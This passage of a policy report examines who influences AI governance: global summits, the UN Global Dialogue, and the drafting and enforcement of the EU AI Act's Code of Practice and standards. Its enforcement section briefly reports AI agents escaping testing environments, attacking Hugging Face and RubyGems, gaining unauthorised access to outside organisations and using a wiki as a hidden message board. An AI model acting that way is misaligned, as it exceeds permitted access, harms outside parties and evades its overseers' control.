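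In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) argue that governments have gradually made more room for researchers and civil society, but that these groups still have little say over agendas and outcomes. They call this a "participation paradox".

France gave outsiders places on a steering committee and in working groups, whose impact Hickok and colleagues describe as variable. A coalition of French academic institutes and other organisations also ran two public consultations. *Civil Society* (Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro, 2025) reports that these drew more than 11,000 contributions from around the world. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro both advise institutions in that coalition. They say the contributions fed the summit's discussions, but do not trace any of them to a line in the final statement. They compare the summit with the French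 Estates General of 1789, where the commoners' delegates spoke for at least 97 percent of the population and had one vote out of three.

India went further. The government set up working groups and expert groups ahead of the summit, and accredited preparatory events by many different hosts. Hickok and colleagues had better access than most, because they work for two organisations that brought more than 400 people to their own side event. Even so, they found little connection between those discussions and the main decisions. The organisers kept civil society out on the day when heads of state and senior executives came to hear the prime minister. Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) criticises the summit's openness because the programme covered nearly every topic in AI, and conversations were so scattered that advocates struggled to build a coalition around any particular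 demand.

Most of the systems discussed at a summit are also already in use. At a New Delhi panel covered in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Policy Debate Turns to Power and Enforcement*, Dhanaraj Thakur of George Washington University pointed out that the leading companies build general-purpose systems first, release them widely, and then see what people use them for. Communities comment after deployment, sometimes after a system has already caused harm. Thakur would rather have communities help decide what a system is for before anyone builds it.

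The summit series has no permanent secretariat, so each host starts more or less afresh, and no official checks whether governments and companies kept the previous year's promises. The lack of continuity is especially hard on groups with small travel budgets, because they can't plan for a summit whose host and agenda they don't know. The New Delhi declaration has many more signatories than the Paris one, but it is voluntary. Hickok and colleagues fault it for neglecting human rights and having no way to track commitments.

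AI developers made their most specific promises, a set of safety commitments, at the Seoul summit, which was much less open than those in Paris and New Delhi. Four summits are too few to establish a pattern, and the host governments had different aims, but there is no sign yet that wider access to a summit has given outsiders more influence over what companies do.

### Dublin, October 2026

The Irish government convened a separate International AI Summit on 14 October 2026, during its six-month presidency of the Council of the EU. The summit's theme was using AI to "revolutionise Europe's competitiveness", according to the Government of Ireland's *International AI Summit* (2026). About 1,500 people were due to attend by invitation, and the organisers did not publish the guest list.

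A few days beforehand, *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* (Carolan, 2026) reported that executives from companies or business groups had 37 of the 45 speaking slots on the official agenda, or 82 percent. Three European commissioners, the Taoiseach (Ireland's prime minister), three Irish ministers and one trade unionist had the other eight. The agenda included no academics and, apart from the union, no civil society organisations.

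Even the trade unionist was a late addition. Irish unions complained in July that workers had no representative at the summit, although it included a panel on AI in the workplace. Members of the Irish parliament later challenged the responsible minister about this at a committee hearing. The organisers then added someone from the Communications Workers' Union, who was to share a ten-minute slot with an employers' group. Outsiders rarely change a forum this visibly, and here they did it through a parliament that could embarrass the minister in public.

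Delegates to the Dublin summit had to pass striking public-sector workers and a group of protesters to get in, according to *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash* (Carolan, 2026). Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the morning keynote. A former European commissioner then asked executives from Siemens, Zalando and Ericsson what kind of regulation Europe should pursue. A co-founder of Google DeepMind called recent incidents "early warning shots" of AI's potential for harm, according to *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (The Irish Times, 2026).

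The Irish government used the event to launch the Dublin Declaration, a statement of principles on trusted, safe and sovereign AI in Europe. Kitson (2026), in *Dublin declares AI is a good thing*, expected people to remember the summit only for this document. The government had contributed €341,000 from its presidency budget, a figure disclosed only because an opposition lawmaker asked, and two state agencies contributed undisclosed sums. Several attendees told Carolan that they saw the day mostly as national branding.

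The Communications Workers' Union also arranged a two-day Workers' AI Counter Summit, whose programme included Oxfam and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. Its organiser, John Bohan, told Carolan that it would represent workers' and communities' experience of AI far better than the government's event. A counter-summit lets critics set their own agenda, but ministers and executives can easily avoid hearing them.

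The count of speaking slots is fairly damning evidence of whom the Irish government wanted its guests to hear. The panel on AI in healthcare, for instance, had speakers from three large pharmaceutical companies and an Irish biotechnology firm, but none from a health authority or a patients' group. The 82 percent figure includes drug companies like these as well as AI developers such as OpenAI, so the developers' own share was smaller.

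The count does not measure influence either. Ireland was then chairing the final negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, and the summit put the officials involved in the same building as companies the changes would affect. The agenda does not show their informal conversations. Many of the companies also had other routes to government, including five of the six that had recently agreed a voluntary safety accord with the White House, which were due to speak in Dublin. In November, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton briefed EU leaders at the leaders' own AI meeting in the city, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). One briefing to heads of government could easily matter more than dozens of speaking slots at the October summit.

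### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every member state. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The founding resolution, UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussing international cooperation and sharing lessons. Its subjects include safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, open-source models and the lack of computing power and skills in poorer countries. It does not cover military AI.

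Each year, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write the summary. The UN provides staff from its existing budget, and governments, companies and foundations can contribute if they do so publicly. The same resolution created a scientific panel of 40 experts. They must disclose their conflicts of interest, and they present a report on AI's opportunities and risks at each Dialogue.

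Organisations outside government could take part by sending written submissions, applying to co-chair a thematic session, or registering to attend. The UN received about 1,500 submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that civil society sent more of these than any other group, and that over half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes that organisations needed accreditation and that nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates the process "partly open".

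The co-chairs counted more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations outside government, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Other published totals range from 2,200, in Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), to 4,200, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The United States' role is also unclear. Aneja and Gupta treat its absence as an important political signal, but *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, by Richardson, a participant, describes a speaker who represented the United States and called for industry to be a full partner.

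### What people said in Geneva

With so many participants, each had very little time to speak. In the session on safety that Finlay co-chaired, the panellists had three minutes each to answer. Governments and other organisations then took turns speaking from the floor, and the microphone switched off when a speaker's time ran out. A member of the scientific panel, who had spent three months on its report, was explaining its findings when the moderator told her she had five seconds left. She had already said that the panel found 40 sets of governance models and ethical guidelines, which are rarely tested, and that when they are, the companies that develop the systems do the testing.

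The most useful company contribution in that session came from Infosys, an Indian technology-services firm that has to comply with AI rules in many countries. Its representative, Syed Ahmed, said the company had tried to build an AI model to translate between sets of rules and had found this much harder than expected. In one international standard, for instance, "transparency" means that a model must be explainable, while in the EU's AI Act it means keeping evidence such as system logs. Ahmed concluded that someone would have to map the rules onto each other requirement by requirement. Diplomats who want countries' rules to fit together need this kind of detail, and they are unlikely to get it unless companies take part.

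Infosys, however, mainly helps other businesses use AI, as does EY, the accounting firm whose representative spoke later in the session. Among the developers of the most capable systems, Microsoft had the most prominent speaker, its vice chair and president, Brad Smith. He has far more authority than the policy staff whom companies usually send to forums. In the closing plenary, recorded in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, Smith reported Microsoft's estimate that 27 percent of working-age people in the global North use AI, against 15 percent in the South. He said that governance had not kept pace with the technology and warned against a patchwork of rules that companies could not navigate. He made no promises in the speech about how Microsoft tests or releases its models.

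Civil society speakers were equally prominent on the programme. Raman Jit Singh Chima gave the keynote after Smith's, on behalf of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of internet access and rights groups. He called for regulation based on human rights and an end to data collection for AI without consent. In the published speech, *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), he said he felt "a bit uneasy" about designing new institutions for AI while older problems of digital governance remained unsolved. Gaia Marcus, who directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked for "clear docking points into institutions and power", so that people's experience of AI would affect agendas and recommendations.

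Tallinn appeared as a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. He said that the leading companies were using their own AI to speed up AI development, that they knew far more than governments about how safe their systems were, and that some of their leaders wanted to slow down but felt unable to because of competition. He wanted international pressure for a safer pace. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first investment round, which shows that a speaker labelled "industry" or "civil society" can have important connections that the label doesn't cover.

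### What the Dialogue can decide

The Dialogue cannot bind anyone. The co-chairs published their 18-page summary in September. Governments did not negotiate it, which Global Partners Digital says reduces its political weight. According to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas:

- AI holds promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build the capacity to use it.
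- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- People should respect human rights, and protect children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

No delegation is likely to object to any of these, and no developer is likely to change a training run because of them. The agreement on human rights may also be weaker than it looks. EJIL: Talk!'s analysis of the statements that governments submitted found no reference to human rights in those of Türkiye, Japan, or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred explicitly to international human rights law. Omissions from a short statement don't necessarily mean opposition, but co-chairs who write a summary themselves can report convergence on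 a point that many governments never mentioned. Negotiating a text would have tested whether those governments agreed. The analysis found more common ground on giving every country access to AI technology, and suggested that this theme could lead to commitments.

The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a slightly stronger mandate. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. Companies and civil society can contribute to these consultations, but only governments will agree on the understandings. The results will feed into the UN's review of its wider agreement on digital cooperation, during which the General Assembly may decide whether the Dialogue continues.

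### Inclusion, knowledge and influence

Hickok and colleagues wrote their critique four months before the Geneva meeting, but much of it applies there too. They want civil society to help set agendas and make decisions, and forums to publish how they turn contributions into outcomes. Their evidence on access is strong, since it is easy to establish who could enter which room. Their evidence on influence is less direct because they don't compare successive drafts of a declaration, so they could have missed a phrase that a civil society group got into a text through a friendly delegation. A forum that wants people to believe its participants have influence could easily publish the drafts, but the summits generally haven't.

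De Mooij is more hopeful about the UN forum in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), published by NYU's Center on International Cooperation. He argues that the UN can bring all countries together on formally equal terms, with civil society, academics and industry present, which no club of rich countries can do. He accepts that this breadth makes the process legitimate but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every country will accept. He thinks the work between sessions will determine whether wide participation leads to political agreement.

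The Center on International Cooperation also wants companies to be more involved, under clearer rules. *Tech at the Table* (de Mooij et al., 2026) surveyed 32 private-sector organisations. A plurality thought that stronger mandatory accountability would improve outcomes for their own organisations and the public. The sample is much too small to represent business as a whole, and companies that answer a survey about accountability may be unusually keen on it. *Tech at the Table* proposes that forums define each company's role in advance, require reports that outsiders can check, and attach duties to the access that companies get.

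These two assessments are more compatible than they seem. Hickok and her co-authors object to giving companies privileged access without asking for anything in return, and the centre at least proposes asking for something. The case for involving companies is strongest where they know things nobody else does, such as the results of their own safety tests. It is much weaker for a keynote on the benefits of AI, which requires no inside knowledge and is something governments can hear at almost any conference.

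Aneja and Gupta doubt that the problem in AI governance is a lack of discussion. Researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms raised in Geneva, some of them years ago, and the UN has no legal power to make companies or governments respond. Aneja and Gupta suggest that the Dialogue separate the questions that still need debate from the harms that people already understand. To address those harms, it could help regulators and civil society groups with practical tools, such as disclosure requirements, incident reporting systems, and conditions in government contracts for AI. A public agency buying AI has more leverage than anyone had in Geneva, because it can refuse to buy from a developer that won't disclose its test results.

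## Writing the European Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts legal duties on any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe. Such a model can do many different tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. These companies must document their models, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, provides that detail.

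Developers and advocates commented on the same drafts of this Code, the Commission published each draft, and campaigners obtained some of the companies' lobbying papers. Researchers can therefore compare each side's requests with the next draft, which is rarely possible for the summits or the UN dialogue.

### What the law gave to whom

The Act gave model providers a stronger position than other groups before drafting of the Code began. Under Article 56, the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) may invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up of codes of practice", while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process". Under Recital 116, which explains the article's purpose, the office could likewise invite all providers to participate and could consult civil society "where appropriate".

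The idea of a code apparently came from governments that wanted lighter rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to imposing "un-tested norms" on general-purpose AI models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Negotiators added the code of practice in the closed talks that settled the AI Act, although neither the European Parliament's position nor the member states' joint position had included one.

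Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies have to meet their duties under the Act either way. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, although this isn't conclusive proof. The European Commission then focuses on whether the company follows the Code, which makes enforcement more predictable, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way and can expect more requests for information. A harmonised standard would give companies stronger legal protection, but none existed for general-purpose models when the Code came out.

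### Ten months of drafting

In July 2024, the European Commission invited developers, other businesses, civil society groups, rightsholders and academics to apply to help write the code. Companies needed existing or planned operations in the EU, and civil society groups needed a presence there, but academics needed only relevant expertise. A public consultation drew 427 submissions. Twelve days after it closed, nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary.

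The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with the risks of the most powerful models, covering how to identify and assess them, how to reduce them by technical means, and how companies should manage them internally. Most of the experts were computer scientists or AI governance researchers, and a majority worked outside the EU, at universities such as Stanford, Oxford and Montréal. The Commission did not pay them for the role.

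The chairs had a great deal of power over the text because they wrote the drafts and, unlike the leaders of a standards committee, didn't need consensus. They could adopt rules that most participants disliked. In each round they took written comments, heard from participants in online meetings, and rewrote the document. The first draft, published on 14 November 2024, was 36 pages long. The second came five weeks later and was 66 pages long. The third followed on 11 March 2025.

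The AI Office missed the Act's 2 May deadline for finishing the code. It said that all stakeholders had asked for longer rounds of feedback, according to *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a notice from STM, an association of academic publishers. The final version came out on 10 July in three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed it within about three weeks.

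### Discrimination and the list of systemic risks

The list of systemic risks determines what the most advanced developers have to look for in their own models. Large-scale illegal discrimination was on the list at first, and its inclusion became one of the most contentious points in the drafting. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published in April 2025 by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with the German group LobbyControl, draws on confidential papers that Google and Microsoft sent to member states.

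| Text | Status of large-scale illegal discrimination | What participants wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | A systemic risk | |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Still a systemic risk, but a new optional category now sits below the list | Google and Microsoft ask the drafters to make it optional; ARTICLE 19 objects to the optional category |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Civil society groups and eight current or former members of the European Parliament protest |
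| Final Code, July 2025 | Not among the four risks that every signatory must assess, but signatories must consider fundamental rights when they look for others | |

The second draft required developers to identify and reduce systemic risks, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, but let them ignore "additional risks for consideration". Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that discrimination belonged in the optional category. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 complained that the category itself made it optional to address risks to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment.

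In the third draft, the chairs did what the two companies had asked. A developer now had to examine discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Van der Geest pointed out that developers themselves would decide what was foreseeable. Civil society groups wrote an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, and the eight politicians told her of their "great concern".

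The final Safety and Security chapter names four risks that signatories with the most powerful models must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination did not return to the list. But signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and when they do, they must consider fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. The advocates recovered some of what they had lost, although a developer can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind.

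Two companies asked for a specific change and the next draft contained it, which is much better evidence of influence than a place on a summit's programme. The copyright rules moved in the same direction. The second draft required developers to check other people's datasets for copyright problems before using them, and Google and Microsoft objected that this would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". A ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright likewise became a requirement to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringement. Several such changes are harder to attribute to coincidence than one.

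The chairs could still have had their own reasons for taking discrimination off the list. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and the third draft used almost the same words. Small and old models can discriminate too, so a careful lawyer might have removed discrimination without any prompting from Google. The AI Office had already suggested, in a note in the second draft, that guidelines might be a better place than the Code to deal with the definition.

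It is also unclear how the lobbying papers could have influenced the text. Google and Microsoft sent these papers to national governments, which played only a minor part in the drafting. The companies probably made the same points to the chairs directly, but the papers don't prove it. The two companies could have arrived at identical wording by coordinating directly, as Corporate Europe Observatory believes, or by both copying from a trade association. The chairs know best why they made the change, but they signed confidentiality declarations that prevent them from discussing the details until July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing.

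The same doubts apply to the advocates' partial success in July. Members of the European Parliament had also protested, and the AI Office consulted Parliament in every round, so the civil society groups may have had less influence than the politicians who agreed with them. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the companies' biggest success came before there was any draft of the code to compare, in the December 2023 talks on the Act itself, when negotiators weakened most of the binding duties and left important safeguards to a voluntary code.

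### The dispute over access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's main charge was that developers had far better access to the people writing the Code. The chairs held separate workshops for model providers. Nearly half of the companies on the reported invitation list, 15, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. About 350 other organisations could not attend. The campaigners' sources said that the AI Office had promised to circulate minutes of these workshops but did not.

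Everyone else attended crowded online meetings. They had to submit questions beforehand on a polling website, where others could vote for them, and the AI Office would normally consider the top ten. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or use a chat, though they could react with emojis. They sometimes had to request a speaking slot before the AI Office had circulated the document under discussion. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

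Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to Van der Geest, officials told them there that only minor changes were still possible. In *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), the European Writers' Council called the procedure flawed and said it favoured the AI industry.

The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Euronews). The second claim is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend. The Commission could more convincingly have pointed out that Article 56 gives providers a larger role, that only providers must obey the rules, and that they know the most about how their models work. The chairs were also free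 to meet anyone else who asked. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", because the Act hadn't required the AI Office to include civil society at all.

A more serious complaint came in June 2025, when the chairs were finishing the text out of public view. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies exclusive access to the latest version. Paul Nemitz had just retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati works on the AI Act at The Future Society, a non-profit. They had evident sympathies, but also reason to be well informed. Everyone had seen the first three drafts at about the same time. If only the companies saw the next one, they could object to particular sentences that the other participants had not seen.

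Companies complained about the process too. Google told the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" from working groups "led by members of civil society". Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Google was right about the number of organisations, but access to the chairs matters more. One non-profit employee told the campaigners that the large technology companies had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined, many of which had only one or two people following the whole process.

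Publishers and authors had money at stake, so the dispute wasn't simply between industry and charities. A broad coalition of rightsholders thought the third draft could weaken their existing legal protections. Spain was among the governments that wanted a thorough revision.

### The consultants

The Commission hired three organisations to help the AI Office run the process: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to model providers. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, and gave Wavestone a partner award in late 2024, when the consultancy was already working on the Code. Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera. CEPS's corporate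 members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

Insiders say the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. They did not write the Code itself. But summarising comments from hundreds of organisations is sensitive, because a point left out of a summary may never reach a chair. The campaigners' evidence does not show that the consultants slanted any summary.

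In June 2025, the two groups said they would take the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). They had raised the issue in April and said the Commission had not responded (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025). Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said, however, that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest and that the arrangement wasn't illegal, but that it might be a problem politically and democratically.

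### Why companies' signatures mattered

The Code is voluntary, and it would embarrass the officials who commissioned it if no important company signed. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources". The AI Office therefore had a reason to find out what each large developer would refuse to accept, which gave developers a reason to seem reluctant. Google cast doubt on whether it would sign, and Meta announced in February 2025 that it wouldn't, months before the text was final.

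Civil society groups could not make a comparable threat, because the Commission did not need their participation the way it needed the developers'. When Reporters Without Borders walked out, the drafting continued. Other groups stayed because they feared the Code would be weaker without them, although one representative worried that their presence allowed officials to "rubber stamp" the result.

Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission was underestimating its bargaining power. Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code, and proving compliance another way takes time and money. The Commission can also give a code "general validity" across the EU even if companies don't sign it, or write common rules itself if a code fails. A developer that pushed too hard for a weaker code might have ended up with stricter rules.

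In practice, the Commission was short of time and under political pressure. Developers' duties were to begin in August 2025, and rules written from scratch would have come late. The Commission had also made competitiveness a priority since the Act passed. The European Parliament's research service noted that this left the Code in a difficult political situation (EPRS, 2025). The American government wrote to the Commission objecting to the Code, and President Trump had threatened tariffs in response to European taxes and fines on American technology companies. The large developers could therefore expect the Commission to settle for a text they would accept.

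Virkkunen stated this aim openly in her invitation to sign. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs," she said, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Leading members of the European Parliament were also fairly satisfied, saying that despite "intense lobbying, time pressure, and geopolitical tensions", the AI Office and the drafters had produced a compromise that "retains core protections". These politicians had helped make the Act and had an interest in seeing it succeed, but some had also criticised earlier drafts, which gives their approval some weight.

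### Who signed

Twenty-six companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta still refused to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

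The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, plus xAI. An earlier copy of the page had 28; since then, eight names have been removed and one added. The drop matters less than the absences, because none of the eight was a leading developer. Neither Alibaba nor any other large Chinese developer is on the list. The Act's duties still apply to Meta and to Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe.

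### What companies have done since enforcement began

For the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce these duties. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the Commission's approach in that period as very cooperative. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a company to reduce a risk. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and in an extreme case take a model off the European market.

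Some developers prepared for this date. In July 2026, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). This is only weak evidence that the Code changed anything, because OpenAI had a framework for dangerous capabilities before the Code existed, and the chairs were partly writing down what the leading companies already did. To show that the Code influenced OpenAI, someone would have to identify a test or safeguard that the company added because the Code required it.

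Compliance was patchy in other areas. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none, a year after publication became mandatory. The AI Office also asked about protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor the use of their models after release. Virkkunen did not mention discrimination when she described the topics.

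The most serious test concerns AI agents that broke out of their developers' testing environments. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July attack on Hugging Face, which Redwood Research later helped investigate. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on an earlier incident, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Independent security researchers disclosed the RubyGems incident in September. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm their claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

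Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Euractiv said that OpenAI had not notified the AI Office, but KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), citing Reuters, says the Commission confirmed receiving a report. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but is vague about how serious an incident must be.

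A few days after the RubyGems disclosure, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting such incidents faster. This is the clearest change in a developer's conduct so far that could plausibly be connected to the new powers. The Commission had warned developers that month to take incident reports seriously, and Regnier had said publicly that it could recall models. But the security researchers had just embarrassed OpenAI, and current and former employees of AI companies were also voicing concerns, so OpenAI might have acted without pressure from the Commission.

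By October, the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission can fine a company for false or misleading answers to these requests, so the answers carry more weight than voluntary documents.

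It is uncertain how far the powers extend. The Act has an exemption for research that some lawyers think puts testing before release beyond the AI Office's reach. If they are right, the Code's rules don't apply at the stage when these agents escaped. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but future incidents may not be.

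Outsiders have gained some access to the models. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess the company's models and safeguards from inside the company. The AI Office had asked developers about this kind of access in August. The timing is consistent with the Code having prompted the pilot, but OpenAI had already brought in outside investigators after the Hugging Face breach, so the breach may be a better explanation.

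Advocates who lost arguments during the drafting can also reach the AI Office through its new channels for complaints and whistleblowers. They may still struggle to prove that a company broke the rules. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers still partly define for themselves what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. If a developer decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk of its model, for example, outsiders could at least find out and challenge the decision.

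## Setting technical standards for the EU AI Act

The Code of Practice covers general-purpose models. The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assists judges or controls critical infrastructure. Companies that sell these systems must manage risks, check their data and keep the systems accurate, but the Act leaves most of the detail to harmonised standards, which are technical standards the European Commission requests from private standards organisations. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

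The EU has divided the work this way since 1985, mostly for the safety of products such as toys and medical devices. Legislators set broad requirements, and engineers work out details such as how flammable a toy can be. The AI Act extends this method to fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* cites the academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observed that this is the first time companies will use harmonised standards to show that they respect such rights. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) asked Corporate Europe Observatory, "how can you technically translate human rights into standards?"

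In May 2023, the European Commission asked two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for the AI Act. Their members are the national standards bodies of European countries, and their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) drafts the standards. The Commission left out ETSI, the third European standards organisation, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

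### What "acceptable" risk means in practice

Under Article 9 of the Act, a high-risk system may pose only "acceptable" risk after the company has taken precautions. The Act doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and tests show it scores women slightly lower than equally qualified men. The engineers need to know how to measure the gap, how far to reduce it, and who decides when it is small enough.

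ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes JTC 21's draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, as a set of requirements for identifying and reducing risks throughout a system's life, with explicit attention to vulnerable people. The draft includes methods for determining whether a company's precautions reduce risk to an acceptable level. Two other drafts cover measuring bias and checking whether a dataset is representative. These drafts turn broad legal terms into specific things a company has to do, measure and document.

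A company can follow every step in a standard and still sell a harmful product. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could "tick all the boxes" while its system went on discriminating. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, acknowledged that standards tend to prescribe a process, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. For most high-risk systems, the company also assesses its own compliance.

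### From request to legal effect

A harmonised standard normally goes through five steps:

1. Request. The Commission specifies what it needs. It issued its first request before the AI Act was final, and an amended one in 2025.
2. Drafting. Experts in one of JTC 21's five working groups write the text and try to reach consensus. At this stage they speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries.
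3. Public enquiry. Anyone interested can comment on the draft through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. Each body's own AI committee agrees on a national position, and the national bodies vote.
4. Formal vote. The national bodies vote again on the revised text.
5. Publication. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and the request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and only then does the presumption of conformity apply. National governments and the European Parliament can still object.

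The work is well behind schedule, and the Commission pressed for faster delivery of the "long-overdue standards" in late 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. That October, CEN and CENELEC agreed to use small drafting groups and to let a standard skip the formal vote if its enquiry had a favourable result, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

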